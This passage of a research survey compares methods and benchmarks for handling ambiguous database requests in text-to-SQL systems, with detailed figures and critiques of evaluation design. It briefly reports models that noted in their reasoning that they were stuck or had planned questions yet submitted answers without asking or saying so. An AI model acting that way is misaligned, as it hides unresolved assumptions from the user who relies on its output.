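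This comparison favours IntentRL, which was trained on AMBROSIA's three types of ambiguity and learned the benchmark's output rules. GPT-5.4 received only general instructions. On AmbiQT, which neither the reward nor the training data covered, IntentRL's coverage fell to 49.1% and its precision to 58.2%. An untrained Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters had lower coverage there (38.2%) but higher precision (63.2%). Still, IntentRL transferred better than ordinary training on the reference answers, which reached 58.8% coverage on AMBROSIA and only 9.1% on AmbiQT.

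IntentRL was trained without written interpretations, so its descriptions might not have matched its queries. Three people checked 92 pairs of descriptions and queries from AMBROSIA, and in 91.7% of their judgements the description matched the query. A user who can't read SQL could therefore usually rely on the descriptions to choose between the answers.

### Searching for a rival interpretation

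Adversarial Intent Resolution (AIR), developed by Yin and colleagues, requires no training. It gives a language model several roles, one after another. One of the test questions is "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", where the price may apply to both or only to the wellness programs. AIR handles it as follows:

1. In the first role, the "anchor", the model states the most likely interpretation and its confidence that no other is reasonable. If the confidence is at least 0.95, the search ends.
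2. In the second role, the "adversary", the model receives that interpretation and looks for a different one that the question also supports. AIR discards an alternative if the model's confidence in it is below 0.5. The search continues until the model finds nothing new or there are five interpretations.
3. The model writes a query for each interpretation, with up to three attempts if the database reports an error.
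4. AIR runs the queries and keeps only those with different results. Here, one returns two rows and the other six.
5. The model writes a clarifying question that describes the interpretations and their results.

Yin and colleagues take different query results as proof that a question is ambiguous. But a query based on a misreading will usually give a different result too, so this check removes duplicates and leaves wrong interpretations in place. In one of their examples, a question asks for all horror films and also for thriller films with a budget of 20 million. The wording is clear, but the adversary produced an interpretation that applied the budget to both genres, and AIR kept it because the result was different.

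The confidence threshold in the second step is a better filter. When the researchers gave the model the whole database and raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, precision rose from 70.7% to 75.9% and recall stayed at about 82%.

AIR also gets some preparation for AMBROSIA, because its prompts include five worked examples from the benchmark that cover all three types of ambiguity. It is slow, taking about 40 seconds per answer, of which the adversary takes about 22.

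### What an F1 of 0.679 measures

When the prompt contains only the schema, Yin and colleagues report an F1 of 0.679 for AIR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.618 for IntentRL. F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in one number that is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

AIR's F1 of 0.679 is an average over 440 AMBROSIA questions, 131 ambiguous and 309 clear. Incomplete results also get partial credit, such as a result with three of the four expected values. The score therefore doesn't mean that AIR found every interpretation of 68% of the ambiguous questions.

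The score is only weakly related to ambiguity. A system that wrote perfect SQL but always returned one interpretation would have an F1 of 1 on every clear question. On a question with two interpretations, its precision would be 1 and its recall 1/2, so its F1 would be 2/3. Its average over the 440 questions would be about 0.9, well above both published scores, although it never reported an ambiguity.

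With the whole database in the prompt, IntentRL leads instead, by 0.786 to 0.729. Yin and colleagues consider the schema-only test more realistic because companies may not want to send their data to a model provider. But AIR's fifth step gives query results to the language model, so the provider still receives some data. AIR's schema-only lead depends partly on Claude. With gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, AIR's schema-only F1 was 0.626, almost the same as IntentRL's.

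A stricter measure in the same paper counts a question as correct only if the system reproduces every reference result and returns no others. With only the schema, AIR succeeded on 46.4% of the questions and IntentRL on 23.2%. With the whole database, the figures were 49.1% and 20.2%. AIR failed on more than half of the questions in both settings, even though 70% of the questions needed only one query.

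IntentRL's score on this measure may be too low, possibly because of how Yin and colleagues ran the model. They report that it returned five queries for every question, with about three different results on average. This is surprising because its training gave a five-query response to a clear question a reward of at most 1/5.

### Deciding first whether a choice is open

Decide-then-answer, which Xu and colleagues designed, makes the judgement about ambiguity a separate first step. Like AIR, it needs no training:

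1. One call to the model lists the interpretations that the request allows, each written out as a complete request.
2. If there is only one, a second call writes its query and the process ends.
3. If there are more, each interpretation gets its own call, up to a maximum of four. The model therefore can't stop after its preferred interpretation.
4. The system runs the queries, drops any that fail and shows identical results only once. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

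The researchers developed the method on 60 AMBROSIA questions and tested it on 150 others, 90 of them ambiguous and 60 clear. They compared it with the plain prompt from the original AMBROSIA paper, which asks for all possible queries, and with disambiguate-then-parse. The same model carried out every step of each method, so this version of disambiguate-then-parse apparently lacked the specially trained gap-filling model. "Single answer" keeps only the main query generated with the plain prompt. Decide-then-search is Decide-then-answer with two more model calls, one to list interpretations and another to look for missing ones.

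Coverage in this table is a count out of 90, not a percentage. Precision is a percentage and comes only from the 60 clear questions:

| Model | Method | Questions covered (of 90) | Precision (%) | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Single answer | 9 | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Plain prompt | 26 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Disambiguate-then-parse | 30 | 47.1 | 8.0 |
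| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Decide-then-answer | 32 | 62.6 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Decide-then-search | 37 | 54.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Single answer | 8 | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Plain prompt | 18 | 61.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Disambiguate-then-parse | 54 | 43.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Decide-then-answer | 37 | 66.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Decide-then-search | 45 | 65.4 | 6.0 |

With Sonnet, decide-then-answer covered only two more questions than disambiguate-then-parse, too few to show that its coverage is better. But its precision was 15.5 points higher, and it made fewer than half as many calls. With Sol, disambiguate-then-parse covered 17 more questions than decide-then-answer, but its precision was 23 points lower. It may be the better choice if missing an interpretation would be a serious problem and somebody will check the list.

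On clear questions, Decide-then-answer was about as precise as a single answer. The single answer was itself wrong on about a third of them, so most of the remaining errors don't come from listing too many interpretations. Precision was measured only on clear questions, so the test can't show how many wrong queries each method added to the ambiguous ones.

The single answer covered 8 or 9 questions, which looks odd because one query can't return two different results. AMBROSIA accepts some differences in structure when comparing results, so it probably matched one answer to several references. The other methods may have gained a few covered questions the same way.

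### Why the first decision helps

Like LogicalBeam, disambiguate-then-parse has no separate step for recognising a clear question. Decide-then-search is essentially disambiguate-then-parse with that step added at the start, so comparing the two isolates the step's effect. Across both models, the two methods covered similar numbers of questions (82 and 84 out of 180), but the added step raised average precision from 45.4% to 59.7%.

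Adding the decision raised coverage from 30 to 37 questions with Sonnet but lowered it from 54 to 45 with Sol. A likely reason for the drop is that Sol's first call sometimes misclassified ambiguous questions as clear, which ended the search too early.

Returning fewer queries would probably raise precision even if the first call couldn't tell which questions were ambiguous, so Xu and colleagues tested whether it could. They shortened each list from disambiguate-then-parse to the number of interpretations the first call had found for that question, then compared this with assigning the same numbers to questions at random. Coverage was 7.6 points higher with the original numbers than with the random assignment, which is good evidence that the first call can partly tell ambiguous questions from clear ones.

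The first call's decision was more accurate on 111 randomly drawn SpecBridge request sets, where it found no open choice in 86 to 90% of the specific requests. With Sonnet, decide-then-answer returned both interpretations for 78 of the open requests, compared with 64 for the plain prompt. With Sol, it did so for 62, compared with 47. Its precision on the specific requests was 96.1% with Sonnet and 93.7% with Sol.

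### Why rewriting a request loses other requirements

Disambiguate-then-parse did badly on the same request sets. It covered only 10 open requests with Sonnet (18.6% precision) and 35 with Sol (67.3% precision), partly because it rewrites each interpretation as a new, short question. An AMBROSIA question has few details to lose in the rewriting, but the film request in SpecBridge asks for replacement costs, daily prices and a comparison between ratings, and a short version can easily omit one of them.

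Xu and colleagues measured this loss on 363 interpretations with all four of their models. They gave the models the intended interpretation in several forms and counted the correct queries:

| Form of the request | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| Open request, unchanged, with one clause added | 80.7% |
| Short question written with the disambiguate-then-parse prompt | 8.5 points fewer |
| Standalone question written with LangChain's prompt | 10.5 points fewer |

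LangChain, a software library for building applications with language models, has a prompt that condenses a conversation into a single question. The added clause can be as simple as "Divide the average price by the average duration." The models did about as well with it as with the original specific requests.

When a model computed an interpretation correctly from the original request but not from the rewritten one, the rewritten request had lost the user's choice of interpretation in only 12% of cases. In the rest, it had usually lost a formula, an output column or a join. A user who checked only whether the system had understood their choice would therefore miss most of these errors.

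The researchers added the comparisons with the one-clause version after looking at half of the results, so they are weaker evidence than planned comparisons. However, the researchers found a similar gap on 85 BIRD questions, where Sonnet and Sol wrote 58.2% of the queries correctly with an added clause and 47.6% with a standalone question.

A loss of 8.5 points can't by itself explain why precision fell to 18.6% with Sonnet, so the length of the list must have contributed too. Disambiguate-then-parse made eight calls per request on average, so it often wrote several queries for a specific request that had only one correct result.

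Decide-then-answer also writes each interpretation from scratch, but as a complete request, which makes omissions less likely. After the user picks an interpretation, the system returns to the original wording and adds the choice as a clause.

### Would the results hold on other questions?

No published test compares all four methods on the same questions, and the people who designed each method also tested it. They choose the data, the competing methods and the settings, and they know their own system best. Yin and colleagues emphasise the schema-only test, in which AIR leads. Xu and colleagues developed Decide-then-answer on AMBROSIA and built the SpecBridge request sets. These choices are defensible, but an independent test could produce a different ranking.

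Coverage also depends on the model. Disambiguate-then-parse covered 18.8% of the ambiguous AMBROSIA questions in its first evaluation. In the later one, it covered 33% with Sonnet and 60% with Sol. The selection of questions may explain some of the difference between the two evaluations, but not the gap between Sonnet and Sol, which answered the same 90 questions. IntentRL has the highest AMBROSIA coverage of these methods, at 74.1%, but it used a model trained on the benchmark and was tested on a different set of 131 questions. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it would beat Decide-then-answer on a company's own database.

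Rankings can also change with the kind of ambiguity. With Sol, disambiguate-then-parse covered more AMBROSIA questions than Decide-then-answer but far fewer SpecBridge requests. On AmbiQT, IntentRL found both results more often than AIR, but its precision was lower, at 59.0% to 75.8%.

IntentRL's reward also worked less well outside databases. The researchers used it to train another model on questions about short passages, and a program compared the words in each answer with those in the reference. Coverage of the ambiguous questions rose from 45.5% to 61.0%, but precision on the clear ones stayed at about 41%, so the model still gave many unnecessary answers. Neither IntentRL nor AIR includes results on choices about averaging, counting or ties, which SpecBridge tests and which are likely to matter in business reports.

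## Do models ask about database questions, and does asking help?

Models ask some clarifying questions about database requests, but they often stop too early or ask about something other than the ambiguity. The right questions help a great deal. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 ambiguous tasks. The model answered 22.8% correctly when it had to write a query at once, and 74.3% when it could first question a simulated user.

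Database benchmarks of this kind use much the same procedure as ClarifyCodeBench. The developers choose one interpretation of each request as the user's hidden intention, and the model can ask a limited number of questions of a user simulator that has access to that intention. The database then runs the model's final query, and a program compares the outcome with that of the reference query.

This score rewards asking only indirectly, since a model that chooses an interpretation without asking gets full marks if it happens to match the hidden intention. Several benchmarks therefore also record which ambiguities the model asked about.

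### How BIRD-INTERACT makes clear tasks ambiguous

*BIRD-INTERACT* has a full set of 600 tasks and a lite set of 300 with cleaner databases. In the full set, 410 tasks are analysis questions and 190 change the database, for example by deleting rows or altering a table. In each task, the model has to complete an ambiguous request before it receives a follow-up, which can depend on tables or rows that the first query created or changed.

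Twelve expert annotators started with clear tasks from LiveSQLBench and removed information from them. They made the wording vague ("elderly people"), left out details such as the number of decimal places, and deleted entries from the notes of outside knowledge that come with each database. In one task, one note defines "urgent care" by a score called AVS, and another explains how to calculate AVS from two other quantities. Deleting the second note leaves the model with the name of the score but no formula for it. The databases add other difficulties, such as missing values in important columns.

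The full set averages 3.9 annotated ambiguities per task, and the lite set averages 5.2. For each inserted ambiguity, the annotators stored the fragment of the reference query that resolves it. For "elderly people", that would be a condition on age. They also checked that each task was unsolvable without the clarifications and fully specified once they were given.

Hu and colleagues object that this method mainly produces underspecified requests, because it hides information that the original task contained. Hiding a formula is a fair test of whether a model asks for missing information, but a weaker test of whether it notices a second meaning in a request that looks complete, such as the gym question.

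### Conversation or free exploration

The benchmark has two modes. In the conversation mode, c-Interact, the model can ask as many questions as the task has annotated ambiguities, plus three more by default. If its query is wrong, the model gets one chance to correct it. If the correction also fails, the task ends before the follow-up.

In the agent mode, a-Interact, the model chooses among nine actions, which include reading the schema, looking up a note, running a query and asking the user. Each action has a price, and the budget for a task with *m* ambiguities is:

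*B* = 6 + 2*m* + 2 × 3

A task with four ambiguities therefore allows seven questions in the conversation mode and 20 budget units in the agent mode. The remaining budget is always visible to the model.

### Keeping the simulated user from giving away the answer

A language model that plays the user and has the reference query in its prompt can easily reveal too much. Hu and colleagues' first simulator, which was given every intended interpretation at once, often explained other phrases too when asked about one.

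The simulator in *BIRD-INTERACT* answers questions in two steps. A language model first sorts the question into one of three categories. The question may concern an annotated ambiguity, it may be a reasonable question about something else, such as the output format, or it may be improper, such as a request for the solution. For questions in the second category, a program finds the relevant part of the reference query. The language model then writes a reply that fits the category, which is a refusal if the question is improper.

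The developers tested this two-step design on 2,100 questions that experts had labelled. Depending on the underlying model, ordinary simulators responded wrongly to up to 67.4% of the questions they should have refused. With the two-step design, the failure rate was as low as 2.7%. Hu and colleagues later adopted the same approach for ARCS.

### What the 2025 models achieved

The table gives success rates on the full set, in percent. "Both" means that the model also completed the follow-up request:

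| Model | Conversation: first request | Conversation: both | Agent: first request | Agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 29.2 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.5 | 8.5 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 22.0 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 12.7 |
| o3-mini | 24.0 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 10.3 |

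GPT-5 had the lowest success rate on the first request in the conversation mode and the highest in the agent mode. To test whether its questions were the problem, the developers had it write queries using clarification conversations that Qwen3 Coder and o3-mini had conducted. Its success rate rose markedly. But better questions solve only part of the problem, since o3-mini itself failed on 76% of the first requests.

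In the agent mode, asking the user and submitting a query made up about 61% of all actions, although these were the two most expensive. The models often tried a query and waited for the error instead of reading the schema and notes. They did much better on tasks that change the database than on analysis questions. In the agent mode, GPT-5 completed 58.4% of the first requests to change the database and 15.6% of the analysis questions. The developers attribute this gap to data management following more standard patterns.

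The developers also varied the turn budget on the lite set, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved steadily as it got more turns. A model satisfies their "law" of interaction scaling if, with enough turns, it matches or exceeds its score on clear versions of the tasks. Some models may not satisfy it, so the law doesn't guarantee that more turns will close the gap.

### What remains when the model can write the SQL

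The low success rates don't distinguish between failing to ask the right questions and asking them but still writing a faulty query. To separate the two, Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the answers to all the annotated ambiguities about the user's aim or outside knowledge, and kept only the tasks it then solved: 171 of the 300 lite tasks and 225 of the 600 full tasks. Trouble writing correct SQL therefore probably explains many of the failures on the full benchmark, even for a model much newer than those in the table.

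On the 171 lite tasks, accuracy depended heavily on the number of questions:

| Questions before the final query | Execution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8 |
| Two | 64.9 |
| As many as the model chose | 74.3 |
| Ten | 88.9 |

The model's score with full information is 100% by construction, because it had already solved all these tasks in that condition. When left to decide whether to ask questions, it recovered (74.3 − 22.8) / (100 − 22.8), or 67% of the loss. When told to ask ten questions, it recovered 86%. The remaining failures may not all come from unasked questions, since a model can solve a task once and fail it on a second attempt.

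Most users would find ten questions tiresome, and many of the questions were of little use. On average, 4.8 concerned annotated ambiguities, 2.9 concerned matters that weren't critical and 1.8 had no answer in the task. The tasks average only 3.6 annotated ambiguities, so some of the 4.8 must have concerned the same ambiguity as another question.

When the model chose how much to ask, it raised 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities on average. Li and colleagues then told it to explore the database, write a ranked list of questions and work through it. The model planned 4.1 questions on average and asked 3.3. After a few answers, it often became confident enough to write the query and dropped the remaining questions without comment. These omissions are clearer evidence of a silent choice than a missing question alone, because the model had already listed the questions it then skipped.

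The proposed remedy, PlanPool, keeps the list of questions outside the model's running text. The model can ask a question, add one or explicitly drop one, but it can't submit a query while any question is left on the list. Compared with the instruction to plan, PlanPool raised the share of ambiguities the model asked about from 80.8% to 87.5%. The share of tasks with a wrong answer and at least one unasked ambiguity fell from 10.5% to 8.2%, a drop of about four tasks out of 171. The gain in correct answers is small, but the correct answers also rest on fewer unverified assumptions.

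### Finding the ambiguities is harder than writing the query

ARCS separates the two skills without discarding any tasks. In one test, the model has to list every ambiguous phrase in a question and all its interpretations. In another, it receives the intended interpretation and only has to write the query. A third test covers the whole process, including the exchange with a simulated user. The results, in percent, include models from 2026:

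| Model | Listed every interpretation | Listed exactly the right ones | Query correct when told the intention | Query correct after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.2 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.8 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.4 | 13.8 | 65.3 | 44.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.5 | 7.4 | 57.9 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.5 | 8.0 | 67.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.7 | 1.6 | 52.1 | 26.1 |

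GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about equally good SQL once they knew what the user meant, but GPT-5 found all the interpretations more than twice as often as the other two. Hu and colleagues suggest that training puts too little weight on finding interpretations. Most models listed every interpretation less often than they got the right answer after asking for clarification. This is possible because a system only needs to find the interpretation the user wants, and it can sometimes guess.

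GPT-5 led, but it never produced the exact list. Whenever it found everything, it also offered the user choices that didn't exist. One spurious choice in the benchmark concerns the phrase "created pull requests", which matches only one type of event in the GitHub data. Another treats "year" as open-ended in a database that covers only 2022 and 2023.

GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5 and writes better SQL, yet it scored six points lower after asking for clarification. The scores are shares of 311 tasks drawn from only 101 questions, each with randomly chosen intentions, so a few questions can affect the ranking. But GPT-6 Sol lost 22.8 points when it had to discover the intention itself, which is too large a drop to dismiss.

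More reasoning improved both skills. When GPT-5 went from minimal to medium effort, it found every interpretation for 59.2% of questions, up from 30.2%, and its accuracy with a known intention rose from 56.3% to 67.5%. Hu and colleagues examined three models by type of ambiguity, and all three were poor at spotting when a question left the choice of calculation open. This agrees with the SpecBridge results on averages and counts.

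### Do agents know when to ask?

Commercial coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can ask the user questions. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a question-asking tool at the right moments. They took 150 database tasks from BIRD and 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and inserted three to five "blockers" into each, which are gaps that the model can't close by searching or guessing.

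Only 36% of the blockers are ambiguous requests, such as one for a list of countries "in the Middle East". Another 42% are missing values, such as the number of seconds that makes a pit stop "quick", and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in the south. Many blockers become visible only after the model starts working. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it had tools for exploring the database, and about 11% when it didn't.

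Here, a function called `ask_human()` simulates the user. A language model checks whether each question targets a registered blocker. If it does, the function returns the stored answer; otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the questions by Ask-F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that target a blocker) with recall (the share of blockers that the model asked about). If an agent asks 50 questions and four of them find four of the five blockers, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or about 15%.

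These are the results on the database tasks, in percent. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |

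The steep drop is partly due to the benchmark's design. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if the reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and nearly always with full information. A single unresolved blocker is also enough to fail a task. Everyday requests are easier to complete without asking. The differences between the models are more informative than the drop itself, because the models faced the same tasks. Claude recovered roughly two fifths of the loss by asking, while GPT-5.3-Codex recovered almost nothing.

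The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom asked and worked confidently from a wrong assumption. Gemini asked about many gaps, but nearly two thirds of its questions were off target. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, much as Claude Opus 4.8 planned questions that it never asked. This suggests that a model can identify a gap without acting on it.

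Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers it found. It learned to ask better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its results on programming tasks. The tests used only 30 held-out tasks per field, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

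### Ask, answer or explain what is missing

ABISS tests whether models can tell unanswerable requests from ambiguous and clear ones. Sullutrone and colleagues used language models to generate 7,145 questions and tested eight open-source models with 7 to 122 billion parameters. At each turn, a model can write a query, ask a clarifying question or explain why the request is unanswerable. It can ask at most three clarifying questions.

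In one condition, the model first had to label the type of problem and then received its own label as guidance. In another, it received the correct label, and in a third, no label at all. The table shows the averages for ambiguous questions, in percent:

| Label | Asked at least once | Accuracy, BIRD databases | Accuracy, Spider databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 40.9 | 17.6 | 22.6 |
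| None | 66.9 | 21.1 | 26.7 |
| Correct | 99.5 | 32.3 | 39.8 |

Models asked clarifying questions less often after labelling the database question themselves than with no label, probably because a wrong label, such as "answerable", led them not to ask. When they did ask, at least 90% of their questions were relevant in every condition, so these models were better at wording clarifying questions than at deciding to ask them.

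Even when given the correct label and a useful reply, the models answered only about a third of the ambiguous questions on the BIRD databases correctly. They answered 45% of the clear questions on those databases correctly, so much of the shortfall comes from errors in writing SQL. Faulty reference SQL may also account for some of it. Two experts checked a sample of 52 questions and judged the reference SQL correct in only 75% of the applicable cases.

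For unanswerable questions on the BIRD databases, the models explained the obstacle correctly 67.5% of the time when they used their own label and 87.6% when they were given the correct one. The hardest obstacle to identify was a missing link between two tables, such as teachers and courses in the university database, perhaps because everything such a request mentions has a matching table.

### Detecting an ambiguity without locating it

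To be useful, a clarifying question has to name the right ambiguity. *CLARITY* (Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues, 2026) tests this with database questions that contain one or two ambiguities. A language model created them by replacing exact terms in clear questions from Spider and BIRD with terms that fit several columns. In one example, a user asks for the "date claim" of claims below a certain "amount". The date could be that of the claim or the settlement, and the amount could be the sum claimed or the sum paid.

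They ran AmbiSQL, the demonstration system that asks users about unclear questions, on the ambiguous column names and checked whether it flagged each question and whether it identified the right columns (in percent):

| Questions | Flagged as ambiguous | Right columns identified |
|---|---|---|
| Spider, one ambiguity | 99.6 | 57.8 |
| Spider, two ambiguities | 100.0 | 20.4 |
| BIRD, one ambiguity | 98.9 | 50.1 |
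| BIRD, two ambiguities | 100.0 | 5.4 |

The near-perfect detection means little, because all of these questions were ambiguous. The low rates for identifying the right columns matter more, because a user who wants to settle the date gains nothing from a question about some other term. The data set has fewer than 100 Spider questions with two ambiguous columns and fewer than 50 from BIRD, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop occurs in both.

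Without worked examples, GPT-5 also had more trouble listing the possible queries when a question had two ambiguous columns instead of one. It returned exactly the right set for 15.0% of the questions with one and 5.2% of those with two. With worked examples that marked the ambiguous terms and the matching columns, the figures rose to 55.8% and 60.1%. As with AMBROSIA, a model does much better when it is shown what kind of ambiguity to look for.

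### Would it be better to answer first?

A clarifying question requires a reply from the user even when the system would have guessed correctly. In a simulated two-turn exchange, Xu and colleagues compared asking such a question with Decide-then-answer, which shows the results for several interpretations at once. Decide-then-answer needed 35.0 fewer user turns per 100 requests on AMBROSIA and 40.8 fewer on the SpecBridge sets, probably because users can stop once they see the result they wanted.

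The interactive benchmarks tend to make asking look more valuable than it would be in ordinary use. ARCS chooses the hidden intention at random among the valid interpretations, so an unlikely one comes up as often as the obvious one. ABISS goes further and removes an interpretation if most of the language models that check the data choose it without help. Real users presumably mean the obvious interpretation most of the time, so a system that answers before asking would be right more often with them than with these simulated users.

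Still, answering first is impractical when a question has too many interpretations. One ARCS question asks for "the total revenue for each nation in 1995". Revenue may be before or after discounts, returned items may or may not count, the nation may be the customer's or the supplier's, and at least four dates could place a sale in 1995. Together, these choices produce at least 32 different tables (2 × 2 × 2 × 4), which is too many to show a user. Four short questions would be enough to establish which table the user wants.

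Each additional answer also requires another query. This takes almost no time on AMBROSIA's tiny tables, but the ARCS databases average almost two million rows, and company databases can be far larger. If a query runs for several minutes or the provider charges for computing time, asking the user one question is faster or cheaper than running three queries for unwanted results.

The case for asking is strongest when a request changes data. Suppose a user tells a system to delete "inactive customers", which could mean those without a recent order or those with a closed account. The system can't run both versions and let the user pick, because the wrong rows would already be gone. It could count or list the affected rows first, but it would still have to wait for confirmation. Nearly a third of the tasks in *BIRD-INTERACT* change the database. AMBROSIA and SpecBridge test only queries that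 read it, so the savings that Xu and colleagues found don't apply to requests that change data.

The two approaches can also work together. Hu and colleagues' multiple-choice interface runs the query for the user's selected options and immediately displays the resulting table. Users can then switch an option and compare the results. Participants in a small study named the preview tables among the features that helped them decide.

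### How well do simulated users stand in for people?

A simulated user has a fixed intent from the start and can identify a question or an answer that matches it, which favours both approaches. A manager who asks for revenue may never have considered whether returns count, and may need to see both figures, or ask a colleague, before choosing. The savings from answering first depend on people recognising the right table, which is harder when two tables differ only in their numbers.

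*BIRD-INTERACT* provides the best direct comparison of simulated and human users. It had human experts interact with seven models on 100 tasks, then compared the models' success rates with those under simulated users. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the correlation was 0.84 for the two-step design and 0.61 for an ordinary one. This is encouraging, but it rests on seven data points, and a correlation shows only that models that did well with the simulator also did well with people. Their success rates could still be much lower with people. The participants were also experts, who may give clearer answers than ordinary users.

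Sullutrone and colleagues had two experts check 221 replies from their user simulator. The content was correct in 95.9% of the replies, and 97.7% leaked nothing, but only 70.6% had a realistic style. The simulated users never give a wrong answer on purpose, change their minds or ask a question back.

CLARITY includes less helpful users, but its conversations are written in advance, so the model under test doesn't choose the questions. Some users answer at length, some briefly, some only in part and some with "I don't know". One user answers the question about dates and amounts with only "made and settled", so the model has to work out that "made" refers to the date and "settled" to the amount. On Spider, GPT-5 wrote the correct query in 79.3% of the conversations with long answers, 77.2% with partial ones and 62.9% with brief ones. Oddly, brief but complete answers led to more errors than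 partial ones, and Sarwar and colleagues say only that long answers give the model more context. GPT-5 scored 70.0% when the user didn't know. In the published example of such a conversation, the right response is to decline to write a query, so the remaining 30% probably include many cases where the model chose an interpretation even though the user had none.

Studies with real users are small. Hu and colleagues asked eight people who regularly analyse data to try free conversation and multiple-choice questions on the same retail database. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants on average rated conversation as more effortful (3.50 versus 2.63) and more frustrating (2.88 versus 2.00). Their confidence in the result hardly differed, at 5.25 with conversation and 5.38 with multiple choice. Hu and colleagues did not report how often the final answers were correct, so we can't tell whether that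 confidence was justified.
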